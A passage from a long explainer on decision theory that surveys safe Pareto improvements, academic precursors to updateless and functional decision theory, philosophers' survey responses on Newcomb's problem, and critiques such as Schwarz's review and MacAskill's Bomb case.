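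If the players can't concede, they can bring in an outsider. They agree never to crash and instead to pay the outsider 24 between them whenever both write "dare", which leaves each with −9 as before. They sell the right to this payment in advance. If each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 24 × 1/36, or 2/3, which the players can split. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this works in almost any game whose payoffs don't always add up to the same total, as long as the outsider thinks a bad outcome is possible.

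They also tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments made improvements much more common and larger, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to use. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) developed efficient methods for finding safe Pareto improvements in some settings and proved that the problem is computationally hard in others.

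Having to agree on an improvement could restart the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues solved part of this problem for programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of playing. If the defaults clash, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and they take an outcome that is in both sets. A program can include outcomes that give its opponent no more than the opponent's worst efficient payoff without rewarding the opponent for holding out. If both programs do so, each is sure of at least its own worst efficient payoff. In Chicken this is 1, the payoff for giving way, so two stubborn programs would each get at least 1 instead of −9.

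The guarantee goes no higher than that, and it requires each player to be certain that the others will not punish a player for using a program that allows renegotiation. The players also submit their programs simultaneously, so the result does not cover a race in which one of them commits first.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, argued that agents can avoid the whole problem simply by not simulating each other until they have committed. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

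DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might first make some other commitment that rules these improvements out. One reader thought smart agents would not need this help, because they could adopt a policy that makes fair demands the best response to it and limits the damage from unfair ones. DiGiovanni replied that an opponent may have committed itself earlier, when it expected the agents to use a different policy. Surrogate goals may have the same weakness, since an agent might have to adopt one before making any other commitment about how it will bargain.

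## What academic work had already found

Philosophers and economists had been studying plans, commitments and forgetful agents for decades before Dai posted UDT in August 2009. Some had proposed rules that make an agent pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker or take one box in Newcomb's problem, and one had written a formula very similar to UDT1.1's. Dai later asked publicly why no university philosopher had adopted or reinvented UDT. Two researchers who knew the academic literature answered that parts of it had been published before LessWrong existed.

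### Dispositions and resolutions

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two dispositions someone might bring to a prisoner's dilemma. A *straightforward maximizer* does whatever is best for it given what others do, so it defects. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their disposition better than chance but not perfectly.

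His comparison is easy to work through with the payoffs from Dai's 2TDT-1CDT puzzle (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population and p the probability that two of them recognize each other. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind. The average payoffs are:

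constrained maximizer = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximizer = 1 + 4rq

When r is 0.9, constrained maximizers do better if p is more than about 2.06 times q. If nobody can tell the types apart and constrained maximizers cooperate with everyone, p and q are both 1. Constrained maximizers then average 2.7 and defectors average 4.6, as in Dai's puzzle. More than twenty years before the LessWrong discussions, then, Gauthier had worked out when defectors would prosper.

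Gauthier also argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, a step that defenders of CDT reject. But his agents benefit from their disposition only because other people detect it, so his theory doesn't apply to a twin on the far side of the universe. In the 1990s he narrowed the principle, holding that an agent should carry out a plan only if it expects to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. By this test, the rescued hitchhiker should pay, but someone who has lost the coin toss in counterfactual mugging should not, because they would still have the $100 if they had never planned to pay.

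Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defended *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the outset and carries it out, even at points where it would have preferred something else without the plan. The usual alternative is *sophisticated choice*, in which the agent predicts what it will want later and considers only plans it will then be willing to follow.

Sophisticated and resolute choosers act differently in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention at midnight, and the money doesn't depend on whether the person drinks. A sophisticated chooser knows there will be no reason to drink at noon, so they can't form the intention and get nothing. A resolute chooser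 forms the intention, gets the money and drinks.

Like UDT, resolute choice judges an act by the plan it belongs to. But it binds only an agent that had a chance to make a plan, and the agent in counterfactual mugging had no such chance. Unlike UDT, resolute choice does not require the plan to maximize expected utility according to a prior, because McClennen wanted to allow for people whose preferences violate expected utility theory.

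### The absent-minded driver

Planning ahead can conflict with reasoning on the spot even when no predictor or other person is involved. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. If he takes the first exit off the highway, he ends up in a disastrous area (payoff 0). If he takes the second, he gets home (payoff 4), and if he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

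Suppose he must choose between always exiting and always continuing. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 on average. He has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, yet he now wants to change his plan. If he always reasons like this, he exits at the first intersection and gets 0.

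He can do better by leaving the matter to chance. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his plan is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

which is highest when p is 2/3. The best plan is then worth 4/3.

The conflict remains, however. A driver who follows this plan reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first. When he finds himself at an intersection, he should therefore give a probability of 0.6 to its being the first. If he now reconsiders how likely he should be to continue, from here onwards, he calculates:

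0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (p + 4(1 − p))

This comes to 1.6 for the original plan and 1.8 for p = 1/3, so he switches to 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every intersection averages only 1, the same as always going to the motel. The only plan he would not want to revise this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

One commenter on LessWrong explained that the calculation counts some trips twice. On a trip that passes both exits, the driver evaluates his plan twice but receives only one payoff.

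The journal published several replies alongside the original article. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, concluded that there was no paradox. They held that a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there, and must take what he does at the other as given. Suppose he assumes that he follows the best plan at the other intersection. Exiting now is worth

0.4 × 4 = 1.6

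and continuing now is worth

0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. But economists and philosophers have kept working on the problem. Milano and Perea argue that a driver who sees an exit should continue with a probability of about 0.53.

In 2009 Dai wrote about the problem in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. His solution was a short program that calls the agent's algorithm at each intersection with a random string as input. The average payoff is highest if the algorithm returns "exit" for one third of the possible strings. The agent never needs to calculate the probability that it is at the first intersection.

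Dai offered six guesses about why Aumann, a Nobel laureate, and his colleagues had argued for something more complicated than remembering the best plan and following it. Perhaps the simple answer was too obvious to publish, or seemed to ignore a probability that ought to matter. Aumann and his colleagues may have been asking what is rational for humans, who could find the simple answer alien, and they weren't thinking of an AI that can choose its own decision theory. Aumann's background in game theory could have made his solution look more natural than it was. Finally, they were trying to solve a single puzzle, while Dai had a collection of them to solve together.

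Piccione and Rubinstein had already given the simple answer in 1997, when they called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", although these guesses suggest that the economists had overlooked it. Piccione and Rubinstein did not think this rule explained what was wrong with the driver's reasoning at the intersection. They suggested that the usual way of maximizing expected utility might not apply when the probability of being in a situation depends on what the agent does in it. This is close to Dai's account of when updating is a safe shortcut.

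They also mentioned the mathematician John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organization whose many agents share the same interests and follow instructions issued in advance. A UDT agent treats its copies much as this organization treats its agents.

Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), came closer still to updateless and functional decision theory. In it, the driver runs a program at each intersection to find out what to do, then chooses whether to follow its advice or switch to another program from then on. They wanted a rational program to be one the driver would not replace, much as Yudkowsky later wanted a decision procedure to be reflectively consistent. They agreed with the economist Ken Binmore that the problem would stay mysterious without "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players". But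 they did not supply such a model, and their driver faces no predictors and has no copies.

### Cohesive decision theory

The nearest academic relative of UDT appears in a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne about a different puzzle, called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (half the apple, then a quarter, and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, over two minutes. Each piece is worth its fraction of the apple to her, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which costs her 10. Taking any given piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so under both CDT and EDT she should take it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9, when refusing them all would have left her with 0.

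Arntzenius and colleagues said that Eve gets into trouble because she can't bind herself to stop, not because the theories are wrong. Meacham (2010) rejects this defense in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He argues that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, with extra options, so her success there is no defense of a theory that fails in the original problem. He adds that some rules don't lead Eve to disaster even when she can't bind herself.

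Meacham gives one as an example. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, its preferences and the acts available. The value of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w. Here iu is the agent's initial utility function, and ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows the strategy. Someone who reads the supposition as Jeffrey did gets an evidential version of the theory, and someone who reads it causally gets a causal version. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that it assigns to the present situation. Meacham calls this *cohesive decision theory*.

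This is nearly the same as UDT1.1. Meacham stresses that cohesive agents, unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's, need no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, so they can pay in counterfactual mugging even if they have never heard of the game before.

He also anticipated the main objections. Several people had asked him why anyone should act on their initial beliefs when they have better ones now. He replied that this begs the question if it assumes that an act is reasonable because it maximizes expected utility by one's current beliefs. He admitted that using the beliefs someone happened to have first would be arbitrary, and preferred the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence. UDT has the same difficulty in saying where the prior comes from.

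Meacham mentions two awkward results. The evidential version recommends leaving the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb. Both versions also recommend that an alcoholic go to a bar she enjoys, even if she expects to drink there, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober. The second result is a problem for any theory that ranks policies regardless of whether the agent will stick to them. It is less of a worry for a designer, who can build an agent that sticks to its policy.

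The idea of testing a decision theory by whether it recommends itself was also older than LessWrong. Meacham traces it to Brian Skyrms, who in 1982 treated the choice of a decision rule as a decision problem and asked which rules would recommend themselves. Meacham shows that neither CDT nor EDT always recommends itself, even for agents who update correctly, keep the same values and never expect to break the rule. Yudkowsky's reflective consistency closely resembles this test.

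Meacham lacks UDT's account of how an agent's choice is connected with other things. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast before the agent was born. An agent following the causal version takes both boxes, because no strategy it adopts could affect the forecast. An agent following the evidential version takes one box, because doing so is evidence of a favorable forecast. Dai's algorithm also takes one box, but it reaches that choice by working out what a program that simulates the agent must return.

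Meacham suggested extending his theory to coordination between agents. A *global* strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and each agent does its part in the global strategy it ranks highest. But agents rank global strategies by their own preferences, so those who want different things may act on different global strategies.

### A causal theorist who takes one box

Cohesive decision theory supplies the updateless half of UDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn came close to the other half, the idea that an agent's choice determines both the act and the prediction. He had been, in his words, "an ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but he came to find the standard reply to one-boxers, that the predictor rewards irrationality, self-pitying. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box. He presented a first version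 in April 2003.

Spohn separates the act from the decision that causes it. In the toxin puzzle, deciding before midnight to drink puts a person in a mental state that makes the scanner register an intention and also makes them drink the next day. When they choose which mental state to be in, they must count both effects, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The decision to take one box causes the later act and also influences the prediction, so it brings the million by ordinary causation.

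He uses three stories about smoking to show that this isn't EDT. If smoking causes cancer, one should not smoke. In the smoking lesion case, one may as well smoke, as CDT says. But if the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would try not to have the desire, and so would not smoke. Newcomb's problem resembles the last story.

The obvious objection is that people usually decide when they are in front of the boxes, long after the prediction. Spohn replies that they may have been committed to taking one box all along and only discover this when they deliberate, just as most people have always believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

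In TDT's graph, the output of the agent's computation also sits above both the act and the prediction. But Spohn's node is an event in someone's head, and the arrows from it are ordinary causes, so he avoids the counterpossibles that trouble FDT. As a result, his theory covers only predictors that the agent's state of mind has influenced, which excludes a twin who developed separately. It also doesn't require the agent to ignore observations, and Spohn writes that nobody knows the general rule for an agent with several decisions to make. Roland Poellinger's reply, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, moves closer to TDT by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal graph, and also arrives at one-boxing.

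### "How big?"

Some time after his 2023 list of open problems, Dai wrote on his LessWrong page that he found it curious that academics had neither taken up nor reinvented any of his ideas, including UDT and b-money, his early proposal for digital cash. He wrote that academia clearly had some blind spots and asked how big they were.

Sylvester Kollin, who had worked on open-minded updatelessness, thought the main reason was that nobody had stated UDT rigorously or published a paper on it. He also doubted that UDT differed much from resolute choice and cohesive decision theory. Sami Petersen suggested that academics might instead ask how big LessWrong's blind spots were, since the analogues had existed since the early 1990s and appeared in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's introductory article on dynamic choice.

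Dai thought this was unfair. He agreed that Meacham's theory seemed equivalent to updateless EDT or CDT, and said he had come across the papers by Meacham and Spohn and forgotten them. But both were published after his post, and each contained only part of UDT. As far as he knew, nobody in academia had combined updatelessness with an algorithmic view of the agent before MIRI's researchers published their work on FDT. He pointed out that those researchers had searched the literature and that their reviewers had not told them to use the name of an existing theory.

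| | What the agent evaluates | Must it have planned ahead? | Why a prediction matches its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | A disposition to cooperate | No, but it needs the disposition | Others detect the disposition |
| McClennen | A plan | Yes | No special account |
| Meacham | A strategy for every situation | No | Causal or evidential connection |
| Spohn | A decision | It must have been committed | The decision causes both |
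| Dai | A policy for every input | No | Both depend on the same computation |

Judging by these works, Dai was right about the combination. Petersen and Kollin were right that someone who knew the literature would have recognized most of the components. Kollin also asked why this combination should matter so much. Philosophers study many other ways decision theories can differ, and his example was how agents should choose when they know they may later think of new possibilities. He also thought that most philosophers would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. (He wrote that they would pay, but the context shows that this was a slip.) He said Dai might be wrong about what the open problems were.

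Dai was more modest in his answers than in his first question. He said he wasn't sure that he would pay either, though he was more confident that we should build AIs that do. He regarded UDT as a promising direction rather than a good theory. He was puzzled that no academics had followed the same path of becoming excited about the combination and then finding its problems.

### What the rediscoveries show

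When several people reach an idea separately, that is some evidence that the problems lead naturally to it. Nesov posted counterfactual mugging early in 2009, a draft by Meacham is dated 20 May, and Dai posted UDT in August. The programme of the Formal Epistemology Festival (2009) in Ann Arbor lists talks by Kenny Easwaran on 29 May, Meacham on 30 May and Spohn on 31 May. Easwaran had described a problem like Nesov's two years earlier.

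These discoveries were not fully independent, however. Everyone involved started from Newcomb's problem and the argument about who ends up rich, so they were likely to notice the same gaps. Meacham discusses a version of the problem with transparent boxes that Gibbard and Harper had published decades earlier, and Drescher used a similar one. Repeated discovery also doesn't show that an idea is correct. Kollin's impression was that most philosophers who know about resolute choice think it is irrational or makes no sense.

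Reading more of this work might have saved the newcomers time. Dai took about six months to see that his algorithm should choose a whole policy. Game theorists had defined a strategy as a complete plan since at least the 1940s, and Meacham's draft already ranked complete strategies. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example of a related fault, in which a forgetful agent makes two choices in a row and can stick with a bad pair because changing either one alone doesn't help. Dai knew of their article by the autumn of 2009 but worked from the shorter one by Aumann and colleagues. He might have found his mistake sooner if he had worked through theirs. He would also have learned early from Gauthier's calculation that cooperators need some way to recognize each other.

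Reading the academic precursors would not have solved everything, because none of them explains how to reason about the output of a computation, which is where the newer theories got stuck. Cohesive decision theory takes up two pages and a long footnote in a paper about something else, and Kollin thought this might be why philosophers themselves rarely discuss it.

Knowing the academic consensus also seems to have held Dai back. He recalled that before he read Yudkowsky's posts, he had assumed that CDT was an improvement on EDT and that philosophers were right to favour taking both boxes. He therefore tried to build a version of UDT that would take both boxes and defect against its own copy. The result was much more complicated than the theory he published in 2009. Although the literature's specific results would have helped him, its majority verdict on Newcomb's problem slowed him down.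 This is one person's memory of his own work, and someone with more training might have learned the results without deferring to the verdict, as Spohn eventually did.

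## How academic philosophers have responded

Academic philosophers have generally not accepted FDT or UDT as theories of rational choice, and most specialists in decision theory reject even the advice to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A few philosophers have examined FDT in detail and published their reasons for rejecting it, and one co-wrote a defence of it for a leading journal.

### What the surveys measure

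Dai remembered deferring to the majority of philosophers, who favoured two-boxing. David Bourget and David Chalmers measured that majority in their 2009 and 2020 surveys for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the 2020 totals. The LessWrong posts *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* and *2020 philpapers survey results* report how decision theorists answered in 2009 and 2020 respectively.

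| Group (number of people) | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, 2009 (931) | 21% | 31% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 (31) | 26% | 61% |
| All respondents, 2020 (1,071) | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 (48) | 21% | 73% |

The remaining respondents were undecided or gave some other answer. The 2009 figures also count people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem, which exaggerates the growth in one-boxing. Among philosophers who picked a side, 60% chose two boxes in 2009 and 56% in 2020, when the survey covered many more departments. Among decision theorists who picked a side, the share choosing two boxes rose from 70% to 78%, but this group was so small that a few answers could account for the change.

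Someone who takes one box need not accept FDT, because EDT and Spohn's version of CDT also recommend one box. The version with transparent boxes would be a better test of support for FDT, because there EDT recommends taking both boxes and FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. But survey respondents were asked only "one box or two boxes?"

People may also one-box for reasons that no published theory gives. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught used EDT's reasoning. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the predictor will put the million in. After some discussion, many agreed that this also supports leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent. Their verdicts matched FDT's, but a defender of CDT can accept much of their argument. Schwarz thinks that someone who can commit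 before the prediction should do so, but that this person then carries out the plan like an automaton and makes no decision in front of the boxes. On his view, a rational agent might end up taking one box but could not rationally decide to.

Two-boxing is stronger evidence of someone's view of FDT than one-boxing is. If the predictor works by modelling the agent's reasoning, FDT recommends taking one box, so anyone who would take both boxes from such a predictor rejects FDT's advice. Supporters of FDT must therefore come mainly from the fifth of decision theorists who take one box, a group that also includes followers of EDT.

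### One paper rejected, another published

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted *Functional Decision Theory* to a philosophy journal and revised it once before the editors turned it down. Schwarz, who refereed the revised version, had recommended letting them resubmit it after major changes, but he found the rejection understandable because the paper still had serious problems after revision. He published much of his report in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. There he wrote that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper made a significant point but fell short in every other respect. He denied that the journal had rejected it because its authors were outsiders, and pointed out that highly ranked journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

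Schwarz also criticized the paper's scholarship. It did not mention Gauthier's theory of dispositions or Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", though it resembles both. It presented cases where CDT and EDT supposedly go wrong without engaging with philosophers who deny that they do. Schwarz said he knew of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he finds problematic. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had misdescribed CDT. They wrote that a CDT agent imagines its body taking one box while its decision function still outputs "both boxes". Schwarz had always understood the agent to imagine its decision function outputting "one box" as well.

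Schwarz also found the paper unclear about its own theory. In places it recommends one-boxing on the ground that if you took one box, you would get a million. But if the boxes are transparent and the large one is empty, then in ordinary English you would get nothing by taking it. Schwarz advised dropping all such claims and saying only that an agent should ask what would be true if FDT recommended a given act. This would have made the theory easier to assess, though it would have left open how to answer that question.

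Soares had meanwhile written another paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist. In a version for a philosophy workshop in Seattle, they wrote that CDT and EDT "both face fatal counterexamples" (Soares and Levinstein 2017). The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in the field, accepted the paper two years later (MIRI 2019, *November 2019 Newsletter*). They dropped the word "fatal" from the published abstract (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

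### An appointment with Death

The paper's title refers to a problem of Gibbard and Harper's. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay where she is or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death is a perfect predictor, and yesterday he chose the city where he expected her to be. If they are in the same city, she dies, and she values her life at $1,000. Let s be her probability that she will stay, which is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus. CDT values her options at:

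stay = 1,000 × (1 − s)

flee = 1,000 × s − 1

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, fleeing is worth 899 and staying 100. But once she leans towards fleeing, she expects Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. On James Joyce's version of CDT, she keeps adjusting until the two options are equally good, which happens when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay. She may then do either, so she sometimes pays $1 to flee to Aleppo and dies there.

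The philosopher Arif Ahmed made the case harder for CDT. Fleeing is now free, and someone offers to sell the agent a coin for $1. Even Death cannot predict how the coin will land, so she has a 50% chance of surviving if she lets it decide where she goes. If she decides without it, she certainly dies. But whatever s is, under CDT at least one of staying and fleeing is worth 500 or more, while buying the coin is worth 499, so CDT recommends not buying it.

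Levinstein and Soares accept that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes a case that is a problem for every standard version. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she avoids Death, she becomes immortal, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

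| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

CDT rules out climbing Olympus because, wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to either city. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so she will die whatever she chooses, getting 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. FDT recommends climbing because Death's prediction depends on the output of her decision algorithm. EDT also recommends climbing, but Levinstein and Soares use XOR blackmail, the case of the termite letter, to argue that EDT is right here for the wrong reason.

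They chose these problems because they thought the right answers were less disputed than in Newcomb's problem. The coin problem may well persuade some people whom Newcomb's problem did not. Olympus, however, has the same structure as Newcomb's problem: the dominated option goes with the better result. A two-boxer can say that the climber would have gained another 500 by going to a city, just as a one-boxer would have gained another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Someone who accepts that reply in Newcomb's problem has little reason to reject it in Olympus.

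Levinstein and Soares use a reply of this kind themselves. In a case of Joyce's, called Murder Lesion, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A brain lesion, which 20% of people have, steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. Only one in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10 and not shooting 0. Two-thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −17. Levinstein and Soares say that the case does not specify how the lesion and the agent's reasoning combine to produce the act. On the interpretation they work through, when FDT does control the act, shooting is worth

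0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

and FDT recommends it. They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Lewis had said much the same about two-boxers who go home with $1,000. FDT's supporters therefore also need an account of which differences in wealth count against a theory.

Since 2020, the academic literature has treated FDT as one option among several. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, mention FDT and cohesive decision theory as theories that agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem, and conclude that the problem cannot show what is wrong with EDT. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, Greene, a contributor to an academic essay collection, makes a related proposal to judge decision theories by how well they bring about what has ultimate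 value. Applied to dispositions, his approach leads to one-boxing even when the boxes are transparent. Some philosophers value parts of the newer work without accepting all of it. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that several considered causal models with nodes for logical uncertainty a meaningful contribution.

### Whether FDT agents end up better off

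MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced that FDT gained more utility than all earlier theories in every case the paper considered. Schwarz disputed claims of this kind because they depend on how one measures success. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin an agent who can buy permanent silence for $1. FDT tells the agent to refuse, because a blackmailer who foresaw a refusal would probably not have made the threat. Among agents already facing the threat, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT agents do better only if we also count the agents who were never threatened. Schwarz agreed that an engineer should count them, but he did not think this settles what a person facing the threat should do.

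Schwarz also suggested making agents resist blackmail by changing what they want. An agent with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down than pay, so it will refuse even if it follows CDT. Likewise, a CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought this hardly matters because the situation almost never arises. This is a serious answer to the design question for creatures like us. It is less clear that it suits software, where exact copies and predictions from source code may be common, and where a taste for revenge could itself be dangerous.

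Schwarz also described a case, Procreation, in which he thought FDT agents do worse on any reasonable measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A reader objected that if every generation decides in exactly the same way, the family could never have begun. Schwarz replied that he meant fathers and sons whose choices usually match but need not, which avoids the contradiction.

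Schwarz later added a case called Newcomb's Revenge. It has the usual boxes, but the demon puts the million in the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Revenge. Someone who would take one box in the original then gets $1,000, and someone who would take both gets $1,001,000. He sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, where the demon rewards the opposite disposition.

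Suppose an agent will face one of these two problems, with a perfect predictor, and the probability that it is the original is p. Its policy for the original problem is then worth:

take one box = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

take both boxes = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000

One-boxing is better if p is more than about 0.50025. An updateless agent can easily make this calculation, but the answer depends on its prior, as it did when No-mega rewarded people for refusing Omega. A reader of Schwarz's post argued that situations like the original are far more common, because people often decide whether to trust us by judging our character. According to another comment, real people also care about integrity and reputation, so they may have reason to be trustworthy without FDT.

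### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill gave the example that academic critics of FDT now cite most readily. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict which box it would take. She put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent finds a note from her saying that she predicted "right" and so put the bomb in the left box. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its choices again.

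CDT and EDT both tell the agent to pay the $100. FDT tells it to take the bomb. An agent with that policy almost never finds a bomb, since it finds one only when the predictor has made a mistake. If dying in this way is as bad as losing L dollars, the expected losses are:

take the left box even if it holds a bomb = L ÷ 10²⁴

pay for the right box if the left one holds a bomb = 100, very nearly

By this reckoning the agent should take the bomb unless L is more than 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

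MacAskill considers this recommendation worse than any made by CDT or EDT. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of its situation and of each option's payoff should choose the option with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible theory must respect this principle, because an agent without uncertainty has no need to calculate expected utilities.

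Demski replied that, as the problem is stated, agents who would take the bomb will almost certainly never see one. He compared MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then says accepting was irrational. In Demski's view, CDT and EDT leave out most of the problem, because they would give the same advice if there had never been a predictor and the agent just had to choose between burning to death and paying $100.

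The comparison explains how FDT weighs the case, but it leaves out the disturbing part. MacAskill's agent can still pay $100 and live, and under FDT it should not, whereas the gambler can't take back his bet. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has seen that he has lost and can still withdraw his stake. The two sides disagree about whether he should leave it on the table on the grounds that people who would do so usually win.

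The exchange did settle one point. Demski had told MacAskill that FDT should maximize expected utility according to the agent's prior. MacAskill objected with an example in which he chooses between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. He used to think he preferred avocado, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He thought an agent who chose by its prior would have to order avocado. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what the agent learns, and that the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" is better by the prior than always ordering avocado. MacAskill's example therefore fails. As with Dai's urn, choosing by the prior and updating lead to the same act.

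Dai thought that Bomb has some force against UDT, though more for humans than for AI. He first pointed out that MacAskill had not said what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take the left box, so the predictor will leave the bomb out. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake. Under UDT, the agent should pay the $100, because its choice on seeing a bomb had no effect on the prediction.

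If the simulated agent does see a bomb, a real agent who sees one can't tell whether they are real or simulated. Someone who cares only about *this* copy of themselves might reason that they should pay, because taking the left box will kill them if they are real, and the choice makes no difference to them if they are a simulation that is about to end. UDT can't give this answer because it has no place for indexical values. Dai thought this was a problem for UDT as a theory for people, who plausibly have such values, but not for AI systems, which we have no reason to build that way. A reader objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left box before opening their eyes. Dai agreed, but said the person could answer that they had made no such commitment, and he didn't know how to reply unless someone could show that this kind of selfishness is a mistake.

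### How small a change can flip the verdict

MacAskill also argued that FDT's advice can depend on trivial details of how a prediction comes about. Suppose some feature of the brain inclines people to take one box and also, by a separate physical route, causes the million to be in the box. This resembles the smoking lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the route runs through a person, who examines the brain, predicts that its owner will take one box and puts the million in. FDT's supporters will presumably want to take one box in this case. We can imagine a long series of cases between these two, including one where the person barely understands what they are doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical difference would have to reverse FDT's recommendation.

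Demski replied that every theory based on expected utility has sudden reversals in its recommendations. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a small change in the situation can make the second act better. CDT's recommendations can reverse in the same way when an agent is unsure what causes what.

There is an important difference between these reversals, though. When ordinary expected utilities cross, the two acts are almost equally good, so it hardly matters which one the agent chooses. MacAskill's example is troubling if the value of one-boxing jumps all at once, from $1,000 less than two-boxing to nearly a million dollars more. That depends on whether a prediction can depend on the agent's algorithm to a *degree*. Let d be the amount by which an output of "one box" raises the probability that the million is there, by FDT's standard of dependence. One-boxing is then better by

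1,000,000 × d − 1,000

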